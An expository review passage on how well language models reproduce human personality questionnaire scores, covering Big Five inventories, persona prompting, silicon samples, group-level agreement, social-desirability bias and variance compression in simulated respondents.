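# How well language models reproduce human personality scores, for groups and for individuals

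## Big Five questionnaires and how language models are made to answer them

Large language models are programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Researchers in psychology and survey methodology now use them to fill in personality questionnaires. The researcher gives the model a description of a person, called a persona, and the model answers as that person might. A model used this way is called a simulated respondent, and the researcher compares its answers with those from humans. Much of this work uses questionnaires for the Big Five, the most common way of describing personality in psychology.

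### The five traits and their questionnaires

The Big Five are broad dimensions on which people differ in how they think, feel and behave. Extraversion covers sociability, assertiveness and energy. Agreeableness covers compassion, respect for others and trust, and conscientiousness covers orderliness, hard work and reliability. Neuroticism is the tendency towards anxiety, sadness and unstable moods. Openness to experience covers intellectual curiosity, sensitivity to art, and imagination. Psychologists identified these five by collecting the adjectives people use to describe one another and reducing them statistically to a few groups. De Winter, Driessen and Dodou (2024) point out in *The use of ChatGPT for personality research* that this origin in language is one reason to try the questionnaires on a language model.

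A Big Five questionnaire consists of short statements, or items, such as "is outgoing, sociable". The respondent rates each one, usually from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Some items describe the low end of a trait, as "is reserved" does for extraversion. To score such a reverse-worded item on a five-point scale, the researcher subtracts the answer from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. The trait score is then the sum or average of the item scores.

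Reverse-worded items guard against yea-saying, the habit of agreeing with statements whatever their content. Someone who answers 4 to both "is outgoing, sociable" and "is reserved" scores 4 on the first and, after reversal, 2 on the second, which average to the midpoint of 3. The habit's effect on the score cancels out if the scale has equal numbers of reversed and ordinary items.

The original Big Five Inventory (BFI) of 1991 has 44 items and lacks this balance, especially for openness. In 2017, Soto and John's *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)* replaced it with a 60-item version in which exactly half the items on every scale are reversed. The BFI-2 also divides each trait into three narrower facets of four items each, so a trait score uses twelve items. Extraversion, for example, consists of sociability, assertiveness and energy level. Soto and John also renamed neuroticism "negative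 emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness", and BFI-2 studies use these names.

Other researchers made shorter questionnaires. In *Measuring personality in one minute or less*, Rammstedt and John (2007) cut the original inventory to ten items to make the BFI-10. Respondents to the University of Texas at Austin's *Ten-Item Personality Inventory* (TIPI) rate ten pairs of adjectives from 1 to 7.

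| Inventory | Items | Items per trait | Answer scale | Facets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | 44 | 8 to 10 | 1 to 5 | none in the original design |
| BFI-2 | 60 | 12 | 1 to 5 | 15, with four items each |
| BFI-10 | 10 | 2 | 1 to 5 | none |
| TIPI | 10 | 2 | 1 to 7 | none |

In a short form with two items per trait, one odd answer moves the score a long way. Gosling, Rentfrow and Swann (2003) developed the TIPI for studies with little time, and in *A very brief measure of the Big-Five personality domains* they found it somewhat inferior to longer instruments, though adequate. Comparing its scores with those from other questionnaires also takes some care, because a one-point difference means less on its seven-point scale than on a five-point scale. The usual scoring, which PsyToolkit implements online, also gives a score for emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism.

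### Four statistics

The mean is the average, and the standard deviation is roughly how far a typical answer lies from it. Three people who answer 3, 3 and 3 have the same mean as three who answer 1, 3 and 5, but the first group's standard deviation is zero. In a sample of 1,000 internet users, Soto and John found a mean extraversion score of 3.23 with a standard deviation of 0.80. Human means depend on who takes the test. The same internet users averaged 3.92 on open-mindedness, while a sample of students averaged 3.66, so a simulation that comes close to one human sample may not match another.

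Pearson correlation, written r, measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. To calculate it, one multiplies each pair's distances from their respective means, averages these products and divides by the two standard deviations. Because the calculation uses only distances from the mean, differences in level don't affect r. If every simulated answer were one point higher than its human counterpart, the correlation would still be 1.

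Test-retest reliability is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. When 110 students retook the BFI-2 after eight weeks, Soto and John found correlations between 0.76 and 0.84 for the five traits. People do not reproduce their own scores perfectly, so it would be unreasonable to expect a simulation to do so. Ratings by friends and partners provide another human benchmark. For 184 students, these ratings correlated on average 0.56 with the students' self-ratings.

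### One simulation, step by step

De Winter and colleagues printed their prompts in full, so their study makes a convenient example. They began with 2,000 personas that GPT-4 had invented. One of these was a 24-year-old graphic designer, creative and fond of design trends, who always has a sketchbook with her. For each persona they sent a message to the model, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, in April and May 2024. The message contained:

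1. an instruction to imagine the person, followed by the description;
2. an instruction to "complete the questionnaire for this person" on a scale from 1 to 5;
3. a request for digits and nothing else;
4. the ten statements of the BFI-10.

The model replied with a line of ten digits, which the researchers turned into trait scores. The table shows this calculation for the graphic designer, using made-up answers.

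| Trait | Ordinary item and answer | Reverse-worded item and answer | Trait score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | outgoing, sociable: 4 | reserved: 2 | 4 + (6 − 2) = 8 |
| Agreeableness | generally trusting: 4 | finds fault with others: 2 | 4 + (6 − 2) = 8 |
| Conscientiousness | does a thorough job: 5 | lazy: 1 | 5 + (6 − 1) = 10 |
| Neuroticism | gets nervous easily: 2 | relaxed, handles stress well: 4 | 2 + (6 − 4) = 4 |
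| Openness | active imagination: 5 | few artistic interests: 1 | 5 + (6 − 1) = 10 |

De Winter and colleagues had the model complete the questionnaire ten times for each persona, shuffling the items each time in case their order affected the answers, and averaged the results. Of the 20,000 replies, 19 were unusable. The researchers set the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses each next piece of text, to 0, making its replies nearly repeatable. Averaging made the scores steadier still. But a human participant normally fills in a questionnaire once, and mood or attention can affect the answers, so the two kinds of data contain different amounts of noise.

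Other researchers phrase the task differently. De Winter and colleagues had the model rate the person from the outside, much as a friend might. The prompt in *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) contains information from a real person's earlier survey answers, followed by new questions and an instruction to answer "as if you were taking this survey". *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices researchers make: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and how they present the items. Any of these might alter the simulated sample, so it is risky to generalise from results with one model and prompt to language models as a whole.

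### Questionnaires without a persona

Some researchers give a model the same questionnaires with no persona, to study the personality the model itself displays. The prompt can differ from a persona prompt by only a few words. A template in *The Narcissus Hypothesis* (2025) introduces each statement as a characteristic that "may or may not apply to you", where "you" can only mean the model. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) tested 12 openly available models on the BFI under three default prompts and three temperature settings, with three repetitions of each combination. The resulting 27 answers per item from each model are repeated measurements of a single system, not a sample of 27 people.

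The results of such tests are hard to interpret. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's scores change when researchers rephrase the prompt or reorder the answer options, and that its answers become more socially desirable when the prompt reveals that it is a personality test. *The Personality Trap* (Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) also treats testing models as a separate field from simulating populations. Researchers can at least check a simulation against the answers of the people it is meant to represent. But a model's own tendency to give socially desirable answers is a concern in both fields, because it may carry over into the answers the model gives for a persona.

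### Silicon samples

The practice of using language models as stand-ins for survey respondents developed in political science. Argyle, Busby and colleagues introduced the term "silicon samples" in *Out of One, Many* (2022; journal version 2023). They wrote short first-person backstories for real participants in large American surveys, giving details such as ideology, party, race, gender, income and age. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, then continued each backstory with an answer, so each participant had one silicon counterpart.

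The real backstories served a statistical purpose. Text on the internet does not represent the population evenly, so a model with no persona will tend to reflect the people who write most of it. Argyle and colleagues separated two quantities: the probability of a vote V given a backstory B, and the share of people who have that backstory. The overall probability of the vote is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories.

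The model supplies the first factor and a representative survey supplies the second, so the model only needs to be right about how people with a given background tend to answer. Argyle and colleagues called a model's success in reproducing these patterns "algorithmic fidelity" and reported good evidence of it for GPT-3 in American politics. They cautioned that it "does not imply that the model can simulate a specific individual", which later work on digital twins tested directly.

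### Kinds of persona

For questionnaire studies it is useful to distinguish three kinds of persona. An invented character, like the graphic designer above, has no counterpart in any dataset. A demographic profile lists attributes such as age, gender and education, and usually stands for everyone who shares them. A participant-matched persona contains the data of one real participant. (A well-known survey of role-playing models, *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), draws similar lines between character, demographic and individualized personas.)

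Participant-matched personas vary widely in detail. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes prompts that contain one person's earlier survey answers, interview transcripts and other personal information. A respondent simulated from this much material is called a digital twin. However, *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to simulations based only on demographic attributes, so "digital twin" in a title is a poor guide to how much information the model received.

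Only participant-matched personas allow an individual-level test, which compares each simulated respondent with the person it represents. Researchers cannot check the graphic designer's answers this way because she does not exist. A profile of "a woman of 45 with a university degree" fits many people, who will answer differently. That same short profile still allows the test if it comes from one identifiable survey participant whose answers are on file.

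Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, used this design with 14,000 personas, each built from the observed attributes of one participant in the European Social Survey. They compared the model's answers to 15 attitude questions with that participant's own. They stress that a person's answer is one noisy observation of an attitude, so some disagreement remains even when the match is correct. The researcher must also withhold the answers under test. Jia and Sharma (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, did this by building personas from members' background and survey answers from before 2023 in the LISS panel, a long-running Dutch survey, and testing them against the same members' later answers.

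### Four kinds of agreement

A claim that simulated respondents "match" humans can mean at least four things.

A comparison of human and simulated answers may concern averages. The item mean is a sample's average answer to one statement, and researchers often correlate human and simulated item means across all the items of a questionnaire. A high correlation shows that people and simulations tend to agree most with the same statements. The simulated answers could still be too high on every item, because correlation ignores the overall level of the answers.

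Real people differ widely on most items, but a simulated sample can have the right mean even when its members give almost identical answers. The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio of 1 means equal spread, and 0.5 means that the simulated respondents vary half as much as people do.

A third kind of agreement concerns factor structure, which is how items group into traits and how those traits correlate with one another. In human data, items about sociability and assertiveness correlate, and the correlations between traits are weaker. Conscientious people, for instance, tend to be somewhat less neurotic. A simulation may reproduce the five groups of items and still get the correlations between traits wrong.

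Averages, spread and factor structure describe whole samples, so comparing them shows only how well a model reproduces a group. Testing how well it reproduces individuals requires comparing each person's scores with those of their own simulation. The simulation should score high on the traits where the person scores high, and it should score higher on extraversion than the simulations of less extraverted people.

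This last kind of agreement can be missing even when the others are present. Suppose a researcher has a completed simulated questionnaire for each of 1,000 real participants and reassigns the questionnaires at random, so that nearly everyone receives somebody else's. Every mean, standard deviation and correlation between traits stays the same, because the set of questionnaires has not changed. But any match with individuals is lost, and only a person-by-person comparison would detect the loss.

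## Average trait scores in simulated and human samples

### Ten item averages and a correlation of 0.93

In the simulation described above, de Winter and colleagues generated BFI-10 answers for 2,000 invented people. They compared the average answer to each of the ten statements with averages that Lovik and colleagues had published in 2017 for a Flemish sample, and found a correlation of 0.93. This is weaker evidence of a match than it seems, because the correlation rests on only ten pairs of numbers, and half of the statements are flattering while the other half are unflattering.

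| Trait | Flattering statement | GPT-4 average | Unflattering statement | GPT-4 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | outgoing, sociable | 3.53 | reserved | 2.51 |
| Agreeableness | generally trusting | 3.50 | finds fault with others | 2.02 |
| Conscientiousness | does a thorough job | 4.89 | lazy | 1.17 |
| Neuroticism | relaxed, handles stress well | 3.88 | gets nervous easily | 2.21 |
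| Openness | active imagination | 4.02 | few artistic interests | 1.89 |

Imagine a much simpler respondent that ignores the personas and gives one fixed answer to every flattering statement and a lower one to every unflattering statement. This two-value code correlates 0.90 with GPT-4's ten averages. Its correlation with the human averages must then also be fairly high, because the correlations among three sets of numbers constrain one another. Write c for the code, g for GPT-4's averages and h for the human ones. The correlation between c and h has to lie within

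r(c,g) × r(g,h) ± √[(1 − r(c,g)²) × (1 − r(g,h)²)].

With 0.90 and 0.93, the range is from about 0.68 to almost 1. So a respondent that knew only which answers are flattering would score at least about 0.68 on the test where GPT-4 scored 0.93, and might do as well as GPT-4.

Other human data allow a rough estimate. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) lists human trait averages from an earlier study that used the 44-item BFI. I assume that each unflattering item mirrors its flattering partner, so that a conscientiousness average of 3.55 means 3.55 for "does a thorough job" and 2.45 for "lazy". The correlation with these ten approximate human averages is 0.79 for the code and 0.80 for GPT-4. Real items don't mirror each other so neatly, and I would not rely on the second decimal, but GPT-4's advantage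 over the simple code looks small.

GPT-4 may have captured more than the code does, but the correlation of 0.93 is weak evidence of that. It also doesn't measure how extreme the answers are. De Winter and colleagues noted that GPT-4's averages were closer to the ends of the scale than the human averages. Its average for "does a thorough job" was 4.89, so very few of the simulated respondents could have disagreed with that item.

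### Five components, and some odd correlations

De Winter and colleagues also ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a small number of underlying dimensions behind many answers. The five they found matched the Big Five almost perfectly. Each item had an absolute loading (the strength of its tie to a component) of at least 0.84 on its own trait and at most 0.21 on any other. The prompt had not mentioned the five traits, and hardly any of the personas used Big Five vocabulary.

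The BFI-10 is freely available online, so GPT-4 might have recognised the items and produced stereotyped answers. De Winter and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that it fully explains the results, because the personas' scores also correlated sensibly with their scores on four other questionnaires, which the model completed in separate prompts. For example, extraverted personas scored higher on sensation seeking, as extraverted people do.

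Many of these correlations had the right sign but the wrong size. Extraversion correlated 0.66 with narcissism, against 0.31 in the human literature. Others were simply wrong:

- Extraversion and conscientiousness correlated −0.26, against 0.21 in humans.
- Neuroticism and openness correlated 0.29, against −0.12.
- Extraversion and psychopathy correlated 0.50, against roughly zero.
- Female and male personas were about equally neurotic, although women score higher in human studies.

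Four further sets of 2,000 personas gave the same five components. Asking GPT-4 for "realistic" people changed the correlations between traits only slightly, while asking for film characters or personas written in Big Five terms changed them more. The results therefore depend partly on which characters the model invents. De Winter and colleagues suggest that the human correlations may contain response bias, in which case the simulated ones could be "purer", but this can't be checked with invented characters.

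### Predicting answers before anyone gives them

One way to avoid the memorisation problem is to use new questions. Monsa, Zohar and Arzy did this in a 2026 *iScience* paper titled, according to The Jerusalem Post, *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore*, GPT-4 wrote one questionnaire from the DSM-5, the standard manual for diagnosing mental disorders, and another from an astrology textbook. It then estimated the average answer to each question on a five-point scale, before the researchers gave both questionnaires to 600 people.

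The estimates correlated 0.71 with the human averages for the DSM questions and 0.85 for the astrology questions. A correlation of 0.85 does not mean 85% of the estimates were right, although TechRadar's summary calls these figures "accuracy". GPT-4 also estimated how strongly pairs of questions would correlate, and those estimates correlated 0.74 and 0.69 with the human data, respectively.

This is better evidence than the 0.93, because no answers to these questions existed for the model to memorise. Some of its success may still come from telling flattering statements from unflattering ones, which is also easy with new questions. The model predicted average answers to the astrology items better than to the DSM items, even though the astrology items did not form the groups they were written to measure and had weaker internal consistency. The researchers caution that predicting average answers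 does not show that a questionnaire measures differences between individuals.

### Americans and South Koreans

Comparing two populations is a harder test, because a respondent who only knew which answers were flattering would give both populations the same scores. In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) told GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to play an adult from either the United States or South Korea, with no further detail, and gave them the TIPI in English or Korean. They collected 1,000 replies for each of the eight combinations in August 2023, with the temperature at its maximum to get as much variety as possible.

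The human scores come from published studies that used the same two versions of the TIPI. Americans scored higher than Koreans on all five traits, and GPT-4 reproduced all five differences when it answered for Americans in English and for Koreans in Korean. The table shows the American average minus the Korean average, in points on a scale from 2 to 14.

| Trait | Humans | GPT-4, each in own language | GPT-4, both in English | GPT-4, both in Korean |
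|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.29 | −0.12 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.48 |

GPT-4 reproduced the directions of the gaps better than their sizes. It produced less than a third of the human gap in openness, the largest of the five. Niszczota and colleagues report the gaps as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. GPT-4 exaggerated four of the five gaps when measured this way but understated four of the five in raw points, because the simulated respondents varied so little. The standard deviation of American conscientiousness was 2.64 among humans and 0.75 in the simulation, so a smaller gap in points became a larger d. Comparisons of simulated and human group differences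 should therefore include the raw points as well.

Another problem, shown in the last two columns, is that most of the apparent cultural difference in conscientiousness came from the language of the questionnaire. When both nationalities answered in the same language, the gap almost vanished. Switching the simulated American from English to Korean lowered conscientiousness by 0.86 points, about six times the effect of changing the nationality. For extraversion, language instead made the difference between the nationalities look smaller than it was.

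Language could also affect the human gap, because the Americans answered in English and the Koreans in Korean, although Niszczota and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that translation is an unlikely explanation. The human benchmark also depends on the questionnaire. In a study with a 120-item inventory, the two countries differed by only 0.08 standard deviations on openness, compared with 0.99 on the TIPI.

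GPT-4's scores were also too high overall, by an average of 1.11 points for Americans and 1.70 for Koreans. As a result, the simulated Koreans scored higher than the real Americans on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness. A researcher who compared simulated Koreans with real Americans would therefore have got the direction of three of the five trait differences wrong.

GPT-3.5 did much worse than GPT-4 in most respects. In Korean, 35% of its replies were in the wrong format, and its answers to the two items for each trait were essentially unrelated. But in English its averages were slightly closer to the human ones, with a mean error of 1.41 points compared with 1.65 for GPT-4. Its incoherent answers may have helped, since noise pulls an average towards the middle of the scale and GPT-4's averages were too high.

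### Spanish students

Ferreira, Amidei and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?*, looked at differences within one population. They used a short version, with 24 yes-or-no questions, of the Eysenck questionnaire, an older alternative to the Big Five. It has four scales, each scored from 0 to 6: extraversion, neuroticism, psychoticism (impulsiveness and trouble accepting rules) and a "Lie" scale. The Lie scale detects people who present themselves as implausibly virtuous, with questions such as whether they always practise what they preach.

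The researchers took the ages and genders of 826 Spanish university students from a published study. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o used each student's age and gender to write a short description of a student, then answered the questionnaire as that student in six languages. In Spanish, all four averages differed significantly from those of the real students. The simulated students averaged 2.21 on extraversion, compared with 4.56 for the real students, and 3.28 on neuroticism, compared with 2.52. Scores again varied by language, with the same simulated students averaging only 2.17 on neuroticism in Turkish.

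The simulated samples reproduced some differences between men and women. Simulated women scored higher on neuroticism than simulated men in all six languages, as in the real sample. In Spanish the gap was 0.85 points, compared with 0.58 among the real students. The real gap is small relative to the variation among women or among men, so it is a poor guide to any one student's score. Simulated women also scored lower on psychoticism in Spanish, as real women did. The simulations did not reproduce the difference between real men and women on the Lie scale.

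The differences between academic fields were far larger. On the Spanish questionnaire, simulated arts and design students averaged 5.86 out of 6 on neuroticism, while science and engineering students averaged 2.03. Business students averaged 4.99 on extraversion, and arts students 0.69. Ferreira and colleagues note that human studies also find more neuroticism among arts students, but they had no scores by field for the real Spanish sample, so they could check only the direction of the difference. An average of 5.86 means that nearly every simulated arts student gave the neurotic answer to nearly every question, which looks much more like a stereotype of the anxious artist than a real population. GPT-4o had also invented the students' fields and temperaments, so its stereotypes could have entered the data both when it created the students and when it answered as them.

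### The tilt towards desirable answers

Most of these errors are flattering, and so are the models' answers when they have no persona. Sakai and colleagues gave the 44-item BFI to each of three OpenAI models 20 times. The table shows the results alongside the averages for humans and for de Winter and colleagues' personas, with the BFI-10 scores converted to the same scale.

| Trait | Humans (standard deviation) | GPT-3.5, no persona | GPT-4o, no persona | GPT-5, no persona | GPT-4, 2,000 personas |
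|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.98 (0.66) | 4.58 | 4.68 | 4.69 | 4.07 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.55 (0.73) | 4.06 | 4.12 | 4.69 | 4.86 |
| Extraversion | 3.18 (0.90) | 3.78 | 3.15 | 3.10 | 3.51 |
| Agreeableness | 3.66 (0.72) | 4.24 | 4.27 | 4.27 | 3.74 |
| Neuroticism | 3.04 (0.88) | 1.96 | 1.98 | 2.11 | 2.17 |

All three models appear more open, conscientious and agreeable than the average person, and much less neurotic, but GPT-4o and GPT-5 are close to the human average on extraversion. GPT-5 is about one and a half human standard deviations above the human average on conscientiousness. The personas brought openness and agreeableness near human levels, but brought conscientiousness and neuroticism little or no closer than in the models without personas. The comparison is rough because the questionnaires and model versions differ.

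*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (Salecha, Ireland and colleagues) found that part of this tilt depends on how many questions a model sees at once. The researchers gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches, starting a new conversation for each batch so that the model couldn't see earlier questions. With one question at a time, GPT-4 averaged 3.25 on conscientiousness and 2.87 on neuroticism. With 20 at a time, the averages were 4.20 and 2.02. Across the five traits, the average shift was 1.20 human standard deviations, always in the desirable direction.

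The scores probably shift because several questions together reveal a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified the source as a personality survey more than 90% of the time when shown five random items. Telling GPT-4 that it was completing a personality survey shifted its answers even when it saw a single question. Salecha and colleagues also tested for yea-saying, the tendency to agree with any statement, by rewording every item in the reverse direction so that agreeing would lower the desirable scores. The shift shrank from 1.22 to 0.54 standard deviations but kept its direction, so yea-saying can't be the whole cause. Paraphrasing the items made little difference, which is evidence against simple memorisation.

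These experiments used no personas, so a persona's answers may not shift by the same amount. But de Winter and colleagues and Niszczota and colleagues both showed the model a whole questionnaire at once, as Salecha and colleagues did when they found the bias. Presenting one item per prompt would be an easy way to check whether the bias affected their results.

It is less clear why models learned to answer this way. De Winter and colleagues suggest that they learned it from human feedback, which developers use to train chatbots to be pleasant assistants, and from text in which people try to make a good impression. Niszczota and colleagues also suspect human feedback. Salecha and colleagues found more bias in larger and newer models, which fits the feedback explanation but doesn't establish it, since those models differ in many other ways.

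The tilt does not explain every error either. The simulated Spanish students were less extraverted and more neurotic than the real ones, which is the undesirable direction on both traits. But on the Lie scale, the simulated students apparently still claimed near-perfect conduct, such as always practising what they preach. They averaged between 5.83 and 5.96 out of 6 in the five languages other than Spanish. The Spanish version reverses the scale, so their average of 0.61 there, against 3.29 for the real students, fits the same pattern.

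### Correct averages from the wrong people

In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei and colleagues reversed the usual procedure by asking five models to invent a person to fit each of the 826 sets of English answers from the simulated Spanish students. The invented people then completed the Eysenck questionnaire. With GPT-4o, the averages hardly changed: extraversion went from 2.26 to 2.16 and neuroticism from 3.08 to 3.06. This is partly because the models' descriptions of the people often paraphrased the questionnaire items.

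The simulated people behind those averages had very different demographics from the original personas, who were students in Spain with an average age of about 19, 79% of them women. The simulated people were around 30 on average and lived mostly in large American cities. Of those generated by GPT-4o, 26% were women and 99% were white. GPT-3.5 produced 91% women, and the small Llama 3.2 model produced only white men. None of the five models produced any Muslims or Jews. Some difference from the original group was inevitable because personality scores do not determine age or race, but each model produced its own narrow range of people.

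Amidei and colleagues then raised every psychoticism score to the maximum and left the other answers unchanged. The share of non-binary people rose from 29% to 89% with GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers know of no human evidence linking psychoticism to gender identity, and they warn that the models may be associating minorities with antisocial traits.

They also built a control sample by drawing 826 random answers to each question, with the same proportion of yes and no as in the original data. The averages were again almost the same, at 2.23 for extraversion and 3.01 for neuroticism. But answering "yes" to one extraversion question no longer made a "yes" to another more likely. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items of a scale are related, fell from 0.98 to 0.03 for extraversion. Judged by averages alone, this random sample would have seemed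 a better simulation of the original 826 than most of the language models' samples.

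## How much simulated respondents differ from one another

Simulated respondents often give answers that are too similar to one another, which researchers call variance compression. For example, the spread ratio for conscientiousness was only 0.28 among Americans simulated by GPT-4. The amount of compression varies a lot between surveys. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) reports median spread ratios from 0.49 to 0.99 in four datasets.

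### Variation between and within personas

Women of 45 with a university degree don't all give the same answer to "is outgoing, sociable". Their average answer may also differ from that of 20-year-old men. The variance of a whole sample (the square of its standard deviation) is the sum of these two kinds of difference. With Y for the answer and X for the persona,

Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X]) + E[Var(Y | X)].

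The first term is the variance between the personas' average answers, which statisticians call the variance "explained" by the persona. The second is the average variance among people who fit the same persona.

Suppose that a persona of age, gender and education explains 5% of the variance in extraversion, and that a model gives each simulated respondent the exact human average for their persona. No other guess based on the persona has a smaller expected squared error. But the simulated scores vary only between personas, so their variance is 5% of the human variance and their spread ratio is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the human standard deviation is 0.80, the simulated one is about 0.18. Better knowledge of the groups would not widen this spread, because the model already has every group average right. The spread is narrow because the persona gives little information about each person.

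The way a model selects its answer to an item can further reduce the variation between simulated respondents. Suppose 10% of people with a certain persona answer 1, 20% answer 2, 25% answer 3, 30% answer 4 and 15% answer 5. Their average is 3.2 and their standard deviation about 1.2. At temperature 0, a model always picks its most probable answer, so even if its probabilities match these percentages perfectly, it will answer 4 every time. All variation within the persona disappears, and the average rises to 4. At temperature 1, the model picks each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer, so it would reproduce the human spread if those probabilities were right.

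### Too much variation between personas and too little within them

Suchecki and Florès measured both parts for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini in October 2026. In their simulation of the European Social Survey, each persona listed a participant's country, nine facts about their circumstances and their ratings of 21 personal values. The researchers used these 31 attributes to predict first the human answers to the 15 attitude questions and then the simulated answers. The table shows the average results, with the human variance set to 1.

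| Part of the variance | Humans | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained by the persona | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Not explained by the persona | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.872 | 0.615 |

A perfectly calibrated best guess from these personas would have a variance of 0.192, or a spread ratio of 0.44. The simulated answers vary more than that because both models exaggerate the differences between personas, which partly makes up for the missing variation within personas. Gemini's spread ratio of about 0.93 looks good overall, but splitting the variance into these two parts reveals both errors.

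The balance between these two errors depends on the question. One item asked whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important values for children to learn. For both models, the variance explained by the persona was about 1.2 times the total human variance on this item. Two thirds of the explained variance in GPT-5-mini's answers came from one line of the persona, the rating of "following rules and doing what is told". Real people's answers depend much less on any such value. On interest in politics, by contrast, GPT-5-mini chose "quite interested" for 89% of its respondents, compared with 33% of humans. A fifth of the humans were "not at all interested", an answer the models almost never gave. In a Pew Research Center report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, Smith (2026) also found exaggerated differences between demographic groups and answers that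 nearly all simulated respondents gave.

Running the same prompt again adds little of the variation that simulated respondents lack. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times for each of 1,000 personas at its fixed temperature of 1. About 70% of the pairs of repeated answers were identical. The variance between repetitions was 0.098 on the table's scale, only 12% of the human variance that the personas leave unexplained. Temperature alone can't explain how much the answers vary, since Gemini's varied more than GPT-5-mini's even though Gemini ran at temperature 0. But with only two models, the effect of temperature is hard to separate from other differences between them.

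Training may contribute. Suchecki and Florès cite evidence that training on human feedback makes a model's output less diverse, and that GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same reply every time to some social-science questions. They caution that this does not establish the cause in their own data. The instruction to imitate a human may also matter. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) compared different models' answers to 1,310 items from 44 questionnaires. Asking the models to answer as a human reduced the variance among their answers by about 61% compared with a neutral prompt. This is variance between models, not between personas, but the reduction would make sense if each model was answering for a similar "typical" human.

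Newer models still simulate respondents who differ too little from one another. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), two people of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of answers to two policy questions between 3.7% and 7.6% of the time. Two personas played by GPT-6-sol did so 46 to 47% of the time, and two played by GPT-4.1-mini did so 51 to 93% of the time.

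### Wider spread without the human pattern

These were all attitude or policy questions, apart from the questionnaires used to compare models. *Large language models as psychometric laboratories* (Carpi and De Vincenzo, 2026) looked at the spread of Big Five scores. Its human sample was 111 Italian university students (87 women, average age 24.6). They had completed a ten-item questionnaire, with two items per trait, that GPT had written for an earlier study.

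GPT-4 Turbo completed the same questionnaire 150 times under each of two conditions. In the first, the researchers prompted it to answer as an Italian university student, with no further description. In the second, each prompt described a particular student by age, gender, field of study, housing and employment. The researchers drew these details at random from lists of plausible values, so the simulated students were not based on real people.

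All 150 respondents in the first condition shared one persona, so only the randomness of the model's replies could make them differ, and it produced very little variation. The real students' standard deviations were typically above 1.2 on individual items, while the simulated respondents' answers to several items hardly varied. Giving each respondent a different persona increased the variation, but it remained below the human level. Both simulated samples also scored higher than the real students on agreeableness, extraversion and openness, and lower on conscientiousness.

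Carpi and De Vincenzo then checked whether the simulated traits were related to one another as they are in humans. Five traits form ten pairs, so each sample has ten correlations between traits. They correlated the ten human values with the ten simulated ones and got 0.37 for the single description and only 0.08 for the individual personas.

Real students who were more neurotic tended to be less extraverted and less open. With the single description, most correlations between traits were close to zero, although conscientiousness and agreeableness were too strongly related. Individual personas produced a clearer pattern, but some correlations had the wrong sign, and those involving neuroticism were especially far from the human values. Carpi and De Vincenzo suggest that details such as a field of study may trigger a stereotype for each trait separately, whereas a real person's traits are part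 of one personality with one history.

The drop from 0.37 to 0.08 is weak evidence that personas made the pattern worse, because each figure is based on only ten pairs of numbers. If the pairs are treated as independent, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly −0.3 to 0.8 for the first figure and −0.6 to 0.7 for the second. The human correlations are also imprecise because they come from 111 students. It is safer to conclude that personas increased the spread of scores without making the relations between traits noticeably more human. Carpi and De Vincenzo note that they tested one model family, one short questionnaire and a convenience sample. GPT-4 Turbo was also an old model by the time they published in September 2026.

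Personas with more personal information can also increase the spread. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026), a study of attitudes to retirement, simulated respondents given a person's earlier survey answers differed more from one another on all four scales than those given only demographics. The extra information lets a model distinguish between people who share a demographic profile, but a wider spread doesn't show that it distinguishes them correctly.

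### Asking for a probability distribution

Researchers can also ask the model what percentage of people with a given persona would choose each option, instead of having it choose one answer. This gives a direct estimate of the variation within that persona.

Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes a 2026 preprint from the survey platform Prolific, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells researchers access to human participants. Prolific's researchers surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and had an AI interviewer question them too. They then simulated the survey, giving a language model different amounts of information. The figures below come from a LinkedIn post by the first author, Andrew Gordon, which Research Live quotes without naming the model.

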